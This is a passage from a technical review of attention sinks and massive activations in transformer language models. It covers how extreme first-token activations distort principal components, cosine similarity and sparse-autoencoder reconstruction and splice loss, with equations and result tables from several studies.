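Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a *key bias*, a fixed key that absorbs surplus attention and need not contribute to the output. They tested this by adding other places for attention to go in their small models.

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
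| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

A learned key was enough to replace the first token as the sink, even when the key's value was zero. A learned value without a key made almost no difference. When Gu and colleagues fixed the added key's value to a vector with a large enough norm, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the added key and 25.9% had one on the first token. Training therefore seems to put the sink in whichever available place has little effect on the output.

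In another version of the bias explanation, the sink's value vector matters. Su and colleagues review measurements showing that the sink tokens' total contribution to a head's output is almost the same at every position in a text, so the head effectively adds a constant vector. This is compatible with the resting-place account if that vector is short. But a constant vector can be useful, and later layers may depend on it, so a sink with a small value vector is not necessarily safe to remove.

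### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a purpose at the level of the whole network. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers of mixing their vectors can become too similar to be useful. A sink with a small value reduces the mixing. To make this precise, they derive a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

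$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(1)}\bar\alpha^{(2)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)} .$$

Here $v$ is a token's vector in the residual stream and $C$ is a constant. A path takes one step per layer and may stay at the same token or move to a later one. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, with an extra term for the residual connection when the path stays at the same token. If sinks reduce all weights between ordinary tokens to a quarter of their size, a path with three moves between such tokens contributes 1/64 as much. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual effect could be smaller.

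To measure the effect, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and recorded how much the vectors of other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token, and the attention patterns became smoother. However, removing the BOS token may disrupt far more than the sink. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters with the BOS token always first. Removing it from these models reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.8% to 0.05% but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its BOS token in the same way, the experiment compares a working model with one that can no longer predict text well.

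The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the BOS token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. But Gu and colleagues compared five model families with a lower threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. The evidence on text length is also mixed. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts, and more as the length increased to 2,048. But in the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the sink ratio was 42.1% with a maximum length of 256 and 46.0% with 4,096.

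Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. They trained one model only on predictions made after at least 1,024 tokens of context, and its sink ratio fell to 13.0%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. This result is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. However, the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts, and this model was not trained to predict tokens that early in a text, so it may have more sinks at the lengths it was trained for.

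Li gives some independent support for the over-mixing account. Applying an attention matrix repeatedly can temporarily amplify differences between positions. Li measured this amplification in real heads and in copies with the weights shuffled within each row. Amplification was significantly lower in the real head than in its shuffled copies for 86% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.7% in Llama-3-8B, and it was lowest in heads with strong sinks. The comparison uses only attention weights, so it shows that sinks could limit the spread of a disturbance but doesn't measure how much they limit it in the complete network.

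These explanations are compatible, because a head that sends its attention to a fixed key with a small value is idle, has a learned bias and mixes less information. The resting-place and key-bias explanations have the strongest evidence, since Gu and colleagues changed the relevant part of the model and the sink vanished or moved as predicted. Over-mixing may explain why idle heads are useful in deep networks, but experiments so far don't isolate its effect.

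### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Shi and colleagues call attention sinks a consequence of massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, they zeroed some coordinates of the first token's normalised vector before each later attention block, starting with those that have the largest RMSNorm gains. This weakened the sink. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 53.8 to 54.3, but zeroing all of them lowered it to 27.7, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. A model fine-tuned with all of them zeroed scored 52.4, so the network could largely learn to do without the vector. Li reports removing the sink in Llama-3-8B with a cleaner intervention, clamping just three coordinates with massive activations.

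These results show that some fully trained models use massive activations to produce their sinks. Even in these models, a sink can form before the massive activation does. Shi and colleagues found a sink in the same layer where the massive activation first appears, and that layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that produces the activation. They suggest that the first token's direction is already stable when the attention block runs.

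Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by changing the model design before training. Two of their models had an extra RMSNorm at each block's output (sandwich normalisation), and one of these two normalised only the queries and keys at the input (QK-norm). DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a few huge coordinates can no longer shrink all the others.

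| 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, trained only on long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for attention sinks. With sandwich normalisation and QK-norm, the largest activation fell by 98%, but the sink ratio fell by only four percentage points. The model with DynamicTanh had the most sinks of all, although DynamicTanh rules out the route through RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this model still used the first token as its reference point, but they did not identify how. The model trained only on long contexts had activations ten times larger than the standard model's and far fewer sinks.

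This is consistent with the experiments on finished models. Training a standard pre-norm network usually produces sinks through massive activations, and disabling those activations afterwards removes the sinks. If massive activations are prevented from the start of training, sinks form through another mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from GPT-2, where the sink depends on a learned query bias, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position, and the key projection. Each of these can be absent from other models that still have sinks.

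The sink often forms at position 0 because the causal mask makes it the only position that every token can attend to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports sinks on the first token in two-layer attention networks that had no position encoding and were trained on data with no positional bias. When the mask let every token attend to several opening tokens, the sinks spread across all of those tokens. Training data can also move the sink, as Gu and colleagues found when they always put the same token in second or third position during training and the sink formed there instead.

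### Gradient sinks

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the usual order of cause and effect. In their account, sinks lead to massive activations during training. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. For the value vector at position $s$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t ,$$

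where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to $s$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If a thousand later tokens each give the first token 75% of their attention, most of their gradients accumulate there. Chen and Yao call this a gradient sink, and they observed it in Llama-style models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

RMSNorm can reduce this pressure. It shrinks the gradient passing back to the residual stream roughly in proportion to the norm of the vector it normalised. In the running example, the first token has a norm of 3,000 and an ordinary token has a norm of 100, so the same gradient shrinks 30 times as much at the first token. In the trained models, the shrinkage followed this relationship closely, and outside the first layer the total gradient at the first token changed little across an attention block. Massive activations could therefore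 be a response that keeps training stable.

If this is right, reducing the gradient another way should make massive activations less necessary. Chen and Yao multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant. This barely changes long values, but it shrinks short ones, such as the sink's, and makes the gradient they pass back much weaker. Models trained with this scaling had sinks as strong as before but clearly smaller norms at the first token.

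However, the change also affects the forward pass, since it makes the sink's small value even smaller. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* develops a different explanation that fits this effect. In this account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations keep the sink's content from mixing into the rest of the text. When the researchers completely suppressed the massive activations, they could restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. If a network can shrink the sink's value in another way, it has less need for massive activations, regardless of the gradients. Chen and Yao's experiment is consistent with both explanations, and no one has yet tested Chen and Yao's explanation in a large model.

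### Models without sinks

The most direct way to make a sink unnecessary is to let each head turn off its own output. In gated attention, the model multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector, so a gate near zero removes almost all of that output, whatever the head attends to. In the 7B runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a separate gate for each head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, with the same perplexity. The gate has to depend on the context, since gates based only on position or only on the token's embedding reduced the ratio only to 41.1% and 31.1%, respectively. A single gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 31.2%, as one would expect if different heads need to be idle at different times.

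Learned sink scores keep the softmax but add a term that belongs to no token:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{w\le i}e^{s_{iw}}} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score and $b$ is a number learned for each head. With $b=8$ and 1,000 tokens at score 0, the tokens share 25% of the attention and the other 75% simply disappears. This closely resembles the learned key with zero value that Gu and colleagues tested, which removed both the sink and the massive activations from the first token.

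Register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that carry no text, move the problem instead of removing it. Darcet and colleagues popularised them for image models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). Gu and colleagues placed a learned token of this kind before the text. It took the sink away from the first real token but developed massive activations of its own. An analysis that pools positions therefore still includes an extreme vector unless it leaves out the register.

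Several recent open-weight models use these designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a learned sink score in every head. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use gated attention in the layers that still have a softmax. The sandwich variant with QK-norm follows Olmo 3, a fully open model from 2025. Other models from the same period, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, keep the standard design and have both sinks and massive activations. The first token can therefore differ greatly even between models from the same developer. Replacing its vector with an approximation is riskiest where later tokens still use it as a sink.

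## How one extreme token changes variance, averages and similarity

Before approximating activations, researchers often summarise them by computing an average vector, finding the directions along which activations vary most, or measuring how similar two activations are. If researchers pool all token positions, one extreme token per text can determine most of the result.

### The first principal component

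The variance of a set of vectors is their mean squared distance from the average vector. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction that accounts for the most variance, and its share of the total indicates how close the vectors are to lying on a single line.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the tokens are extreme and all have the same activation. The other tokens have variance $s^2$ around their own average, which lies at distance $M$ from the extreme activation. The pooled average is then $pM$ away from the ordinary average and $(1-p)M$ away from the extreme tokens, so the total variance is

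$$(1-p)\left(s^2+p^2M^2\right)+p(1-p)^2M^2=(1-p)s^2+p(1-p)M^2 .$$

The last term lies entirely along the line between the two groups. If it is large, PC1 follows that line, and the small part of the ordinary variance that also lies along it makes little difference. PC1's share is then

$$w_1\approx\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{(1-p)s^2+p(1-p)M^2}=\frac{pM^2}{s^2+pM^2}.$$

In the running example, the first token is about 3,000 away from the others. The others have a spread of about 100 if they point in varied directions, so $M/s$ is 30. With one extreme token in a text of $n$ tokens, $p=1/n$ and the share is $900/(900+n)$. This is 88% at 128 tokens, 50% at 900 and 31% at 2,048. The same model therefore seems to have almost one-dimensional activations in short texts and much more varied ones in long texts.

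Delisle and Tan measured this effect in the middle of Pythia-160M, where PC1's share of the variance was 87.6% with 128-token contexts, 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. The close match with the example is partly luck, because this model also has extreme tokens at later positions.

The extreme token also shifts the pooled average by $pM$, which is 23 at 128 tokens and 1.5 at 2,048. A shift of 23 can matter a lot when the ordinary vectors, each of length 100, mostly cancel when averaged. In Pythia-1.4B, the average activation had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.95 with PC1. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) similarly notes that the average concentrates on the massive coordinates in models with strong massive activations. The same shift affects probes that average over a short prompt.

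A separate average for each position can work much better than one average for all positions. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 component with its average and measured the model's loss. The loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61 with one average but stayed at 2.60 with separate ones. The loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with one average and still reached 4.44 with separate ones. Position therefore predicts the important part of this component in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model.

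### Dropping position 0

Delisle and Tan tested the role of position more directly by recomputing PC1 without certain tokens. They used 128 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at 128 tokens, and activations from the middle layer of each model. The table shows PC1's share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
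| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token, the first token is practically the only one with massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping the first token hardly changes the result, because other extreme tokens remain. About 1.3% of the tokens in these passages are first tokens, but Delisle and Tan found very large norms at 2.9% of tokens in Pythia and 1.9% in Qwen. Qwen's figures imply that $M/s$ is about 200, and with that ratio the formula still gives PC1 a 99.6% share even if only 0.6% of tokens are extreme.

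Without its BOS token, the Llama model has massive activations at later positions as well as at position 0. If the later ones are as large, one such token in every four passages would explain the 91.3%.

Gemma-2-2B probably behaves like GPT-2 and Llama, except that no other token becomes extreme when the BOS token is missing. Its share collapses only when special tokens are left out, and the likely reason is padding. To process several texts together, researchers fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens. If these go on the left, the first slot of a short text contains padding, and the BOS token comes later. Delisle and Tan describe padding on the right for their SAE training, but the Gemma results fit padding on the left. With a limit of 512 tokens, which none of the passages reached, dropping the first slot left the share at exactly 70.79%. With a limit of 128, the token counts imply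 that about 50 of the 128 passages filled the window, so only those would have had the BOS token in the first slot. Removing 50 of 128 BOS tokens should reduce the share from 76.5% to about 66.6%, and the measured value was 66.7%.

A researcher who only needs activations from one late position may not have to correct for these effects. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a single coordinate held 32% of the variance in a Llama-3.1 model, which seemed to make every geometric measurement of the model unreliable. But at the token used to study the model's refusals, the outlier was absent and the variance was spread over roughly 13 dimensions.

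### Are middle-layer representations compressed?

Activations in the middle layers of many language models seem to occupy very few dimensions, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace both this pattern and attention sinks to massive activations. They measure compression by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j ,$$

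where $p_j$ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th main direction. Unlike Delisle and Tan, they do not subtract the average first. The entropy is zero when all activations lie along one direction. They prove that the largest share satisfies

$$p_1\ge\frac{\|x_0\|^2+\alpha R}{\|x_0\|^2+R},$$

where $x_0$ is the first token's activation, $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the others align with $x_0$. In the running example with 128 tokens, $\|x_0\|^2$ is 9 million and $R$ is 1.27 million, so $p_1$ is at least 88% even if no other token aligns with the first.

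In six models, the entropy fell in the same layers where the BOS token's norm jumped and sinks appeared. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token in Llama-3-8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In some other models, sinks remained after the compression had gone, so the two effects can be separated.

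This is good evidence that massive activations cause the measured compression, but weaker evidence for Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' broader theory that the middle layers compress information and discard redundancies. The bound depends mainly on one long vector and holds even if the other tokens stay as varied as before. They do appear to stay varied in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where Delisle and Tan found that no direction accounts for more than 4% of the variance once position 0 is removed. Computing the entropy without the extreme tokens would test whether ordinary tokens are compressed.

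### Coordinates that are large at every position

Some coordinates are unusually large at nearly all tokens, so excluding position 0 does not remove them. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the same few coordinates stand out at every position but are most extreme at the first. It argues that the outliers that appear at every position have a different cause from the attention sink and need a different remedy.

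These outlier dimensions have a large effect on cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two activations point the same way. It is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose two vectors have 767 unrelated coordinates of typical size 1 and one coordinate that equals 30 in both. Their cosine similarity is about $900/(900+767)=0.54$, although they share only one coordinate. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that the similarity approaches 1 as the shared value grows.

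In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the similarity between tokens in four early transformers, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the largest contributors and calculated how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained.

| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
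|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

The last two columns matter most. A large but constant coordinate makes all pairs of tokens look more alike, with little effect on which pairs are most similar. But in these layers the dominant coordinates also vary between tokens, so one to three of them largely determine which tokens seem similar.

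Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates respond strongly to position 0, to full stops or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens at position 0 had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. The average for tokens at other positions was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, which is still high for random pairs.

### What the outlier dimensions do

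Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates in the later layers to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity left the predictions almost unchanged. This suggested that cosine similarity mostly reflects coordinates the model barely uses.

Later work gives these dimensions a larger role. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links their size in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight newer models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 texts was in the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had 4 to 36 such coordinates, out of several thousand.

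In Pythia-12B, setting all 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random coordinates had no noticeable effect. Without the outliers, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, it predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7% of the time. The outliers therefore seem to push the model towards common words, and the other coordinates can override them when a rarer word fits better. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are exceptions, since both lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outliers.

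The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates one at a time from older models, whereas Macocco and colleagues removed the whole group at once. Macocco and colleagues also found that most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, and that none of the last layers they tested had massive activations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the extreme first token in the middle of a network.

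### Correcting the measurements

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

In tests on four datasets of human similarity ratings for word pairs, standardisation brought cosine similarity closer to the ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the average alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest.

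However, if the sample includes position 0, standardisation can shrink the differences between ordinary tokens. Suppose the first token has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate where ordinary tokens have values around 1. In 128-token texts, the pooled standard deviation of that coordinate is about 264, so differences between ordinary tokens shrink to about 0.004 and the coordinate has almost no effect when they are compared. The first token is still 11 standard deviations from the average. In 2,048-token texts it is 45 away, so the standardised values still depend on the length of the text.

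Researchers still use different corrections. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) subtracts the average before computing any metrics. This removes a constant offset but cannot reduce PC1's share of the variance, because variance is already measured from the average. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before comparing activations from clean and altered texts. The choice of coordinates can depend on whether the sample includes position 0, because a single extreme token per text can give the coordinates where it is extreme the highest variance.

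## What happens when a reconstruction replaces the first token's activation

When an SAE's reconstruction replaces the first token's activation, the model computes with the reconstruction error, and later tokens attend to it. An extreme first token can also dominate an average or a principal component, but that doesn't affect the model itself.

### Error by position

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found low relative error but high splice loss at position 0. The high splice loss appeared only in layers where the first token's norm was extreme. In the earliest layers and the final layer, where the norm is closer to normal, the loss was more in line with the error. In their 64-token texts, later tokens were harder to reconstruct than earlier ones.

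Error and splice loss can also diverge for reasons unrelated to position. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, relative error over all positions falls, but splice loss keeps rising.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and plotted the same two measures over much longer texts. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, reconstruction error was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For SAEs trained on the residual stream, it kept rising and gradually levelled off. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens, and for feed-forward outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Splice loss was noisy but seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens, especially for the residual stream.

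The two studies seem to disagree about splice loss because they measured it on different tokens. Gemma models have a BOS token at position 0, and Lieberum and colleagues excluded it from both the training data and the averages.

| | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
| Earliest position measured | 0 | 1, after the BOS token |
| Reconstruction error there | Lowest of all positions | Close to zero |
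| Splice loss there | Much higher than elsewhere, in layers with extreme norms | Perhaps slightly lower than elsewhere |

SAEs have their highest splice loss at position 0, at least in GPT-2 small, even though their reconstruction error is lowest there. Neither measure shows an unusual failure at the next few positions.

Lieberum and colleagues took a similar precaution with SAEs for a chat version of Gemma. They excluded the whole fixed prefix that introduces the user's message from training because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every text.

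### Why early tokens are easy to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues suggest that later activations contain more features. A token near the start has little text before it, so its activation can contain little information beyond the token itself. The activation at position 500 may also reflect the topic, the language and the sentence structure, and the SAE has to represent all of this with the same limited number of features.

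Another explanation, from *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), is that SAEs are trained on the same short sequences many times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a fixed BOS token, there is one possible activation at position 0, at most 50,000 at position 1 and 2.5 billion at position 2. If the training data has 300 million tokens split into texts of 256 tokens, there are about 1.2 million texts. Each possible activation at position 1 then appears about 23 times on average, and a token that starts 1% of the texts produces nearly 12,000 identical activations, which the SAE can memorise.

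To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm ran a published GPT-2 SAE on single tokens, each preceded by a BOS token. The more common the token was in ordinary text, the smaller the reconstruction error and the fewer features the SAE used. Every input had the same amount of context, so a lack of context cannot explain the difference. The relationship was weaker for pairs of tokens.

They then gave the SAE a table with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that it no longer had to use features to reconstruct the token itself:

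$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}+T(t),$$

where $T(t)$ is the stored vector for the current token $t$. At the start of training, this vector is based on the token's activation directly after a BOS token. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the splice loss from 7.6% to 4.5% of the model's normal loss, although these SAEs had only a short training run. In GPT-2, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features.

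This result shows that much of an activation depends on the current token even deep in a network, and that ordinary SAEs use many features to represent that token. It doesn't show how much of the rise in error with position comes from memorisation and how much from growing context. Both explanations apply most strongly at position 0, because a fixed BOS token gives the SAE the same vector in every text.

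Some researchers avoid the issue by discarding early tokens. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the part of activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used texts of 1,024 tokens but kept only activations after position 200, because Lieberum and colleagues had found earlier tokens easier to reconstruct and they wanted to remove the effect of position. This control is sensible for their question, but it means that their main result, that a linear function of the activation predicts 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, was not tested on the first token.

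Delisle and Tan more recently compared average FVU with and without position 0. For a published SAE on Pythia-160M, the FVU in 128-token texts was 2.4% with all tokens and 4.0% without the first. In 512-token texts, the figures were 6.3% and 8.6%. Including the first token, which is the easiest to reconstruct, therefore lowers the average, by a larger proportion in the shorter texts.

### What remains after the large component cancels

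Suppose an SAE reconstructs the first token's activation with a squared error of 0.1% of its squared norm. In the running example, the squared norm is 9 million, so the squared error is 9,000 and the error vector has a length of about 95, almost as long as an ordinary token's activation.

In the middle layers, such an error turns the first token's activation by less than 2 degrees, even if the two are at right angles. But the step-down blocks near the output subtract the activation's large component and leave the error in place. If the rest of the original vector has length 100, an error of length 95 at right angles to it changes its direction by more than 40 degrees. The model then predicts the token at position 1 from this distorted vector.

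This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results from GPT-2. Position 0 attends only to itself, so a bad prediction there can't come from a weaker sink at later positions. Gao and colleagues also suspect that the model subtracts the large component in the final layer, where it is no longer useful. If so, an SAE can get an excellent score by reproducing that component, which hardly affects the prediction at position 0, while losing the small part of the activation that does affect it.

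Delisle and Tan measured the squared error outside PC1, which accounts for nearly all of their SAEs' error. The table gives its square root, so the figures are typical lengths of the error vector.

| Model | Error at large-norm tokens | Error at ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16 | 24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 145 | 34 |

The illustration overstates the error for the GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs, whose error vectors are shorter at large-norm tokens than at ordinary ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error vectors are more than four times as long at large-norm tokens as at ordinary ones.

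How the training activations are scaled probably matters here. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on activations at their original scale, so the training loss penalized an error of length 95 equally at every token. Gao and colleagues first scaled every activation to length 1, so only the relative error counted. Restoring the original scale makes the same relative error 30 times as long at the first token as at an ordinary one. When Delisle and Tan also tried scaling GPT-2 activations to the same length, the model's loss with the reconstructions was slightly higher (4.13 against 4.11). In Pythia-1.4B, the two losses were almost equal.

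A bad prediction at position 0 has little effect on the average loss. In a text of 128 tokens, it is one of 127 predictions, so raising its loss by 1 raises the average by less than 0.01. If replacing the first token's activation raises the average by much more than this, it must also have made predictions at later positions worse.

### When an error weakens the sink

Later tokens depend on the first token mainly as an attention sink. In the earlier example, 1,000 ordinary tokens had a score of 0 and the sink had a score of 8, which gave it 75% of the attention. If an error in the reconstruction reduces the sink's score to 6, its share becomes

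$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+1000}=\frac{403}{1403}\approx 29\% .$$

The ordinary tokens' share rises from 25% to 71%. A head that added little to the residual stream now adds almost three times as much, and this can happen in many heads and at every later position.

Only a fairly large error disrupts the attention sink. RMSNorm removes any error in length, so if the first token's activation has length 3,000, a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is 10% too short leaves every key unchanged, despite an error of length 300. Only the part of the error at right angles to the activation can change the score. Suppose a head is as sensitive to that part as it is to the activation's own direction. A right-angle error of length 95 is about 3% of the activation's length, so it lowers a score of 8 by about 0.25 and reduces the sink's attention from 75% to 70%. To lower the score by 2, the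 error would need a length of about 750, which is about 6% of the activation's squared norm when squared.

These figures are only a rough guide, because real heads are more sensitive to some directions than others, so an error's length alone does not determine how much harm it does. Engels and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random errors of the same length. The gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations.

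An error can also reach later tokens through the sink's value vector. This vector is normally short, but the error may change coordinates whose value weights are not small. Each later token then receives the resulting error in proportion to its attention to the sink.

If this account is right, an accurate SAE should leave the attention sink mostly intact, while one that reconstructs the first token's activation badly should raise the loss throughout the text.

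### SAEs that never saw the extreme tokens

To test this directly, Delisle and Tan removed from the training data every activation whose norm, after subtracting the average activation, was more than ten times the median. They trained SAEs on the rest, then used them to replace activations at all tokens, including the extreme ones. The results are averages over three training runs. "Ordinary tokens" are those below the cutoff.

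| Model | Loss, standard SAE | Loss, filtered SAE | FVU on all tokens, standard | FVU on all tokens, filtered | FVU on ordinary tokens, standard | FVU on ordinary tokens, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 0.4% | 353% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 0.9% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 0.04% | 31.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 4.4% | 644% | 17.4% | 17.2% |

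In GPT-2, the filtered SAE raised the loss by 1.21 more than the standard SAE did. The standard SAE's entire splice loss was 0.08 on a separate set of texts. The two SAEs were equally good on ordinary tokens, so nearly all of the extra loss must come from the extreme tokens, which in GPT-2 are the first tokens and make up only 1.4% of the total. The same reasoning applies to Gemma-2-2B, where the extreme token is usually the BOS token.

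The evidence is less clear for the other two models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because the filter also removed extreme tokens that appear later in the text. In Qwen, the filtered SAE was also somewhat worse on ordinary tokens, which could account for part of its extra loss.

An FVU above 100% means the SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation. The GPT-2 figure implies that the error at a typical extreme token was nearly twice as long as the activation. The encoder multiplies its input by fixed weights, so an unusually long vector produces unusually strong features. The decoder then adds up the directions of those features, even if none of them suits the token.

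Delisle and Tan also report the error outside PC1, so we can work out how each SAE failed. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the filtered SAEs lost the large component along PC1 and added an even larger error in other directions. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they reproduced the PC1 component with less than 1% squared error. Most of their error was at right angles to PC1, enough to turn a typical extreme vector by roughly 16 degrees in Pythia and 30 degrees in Qwen.

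These differences help explain the comparison with their earlier experiment, which averaged PC1 over all tokens. That averaging removes the large component without adding an error in other directions.

| Model | Rise in loss from averaging PC1 | Extra loss from the filtered SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.87 | 0.36 |

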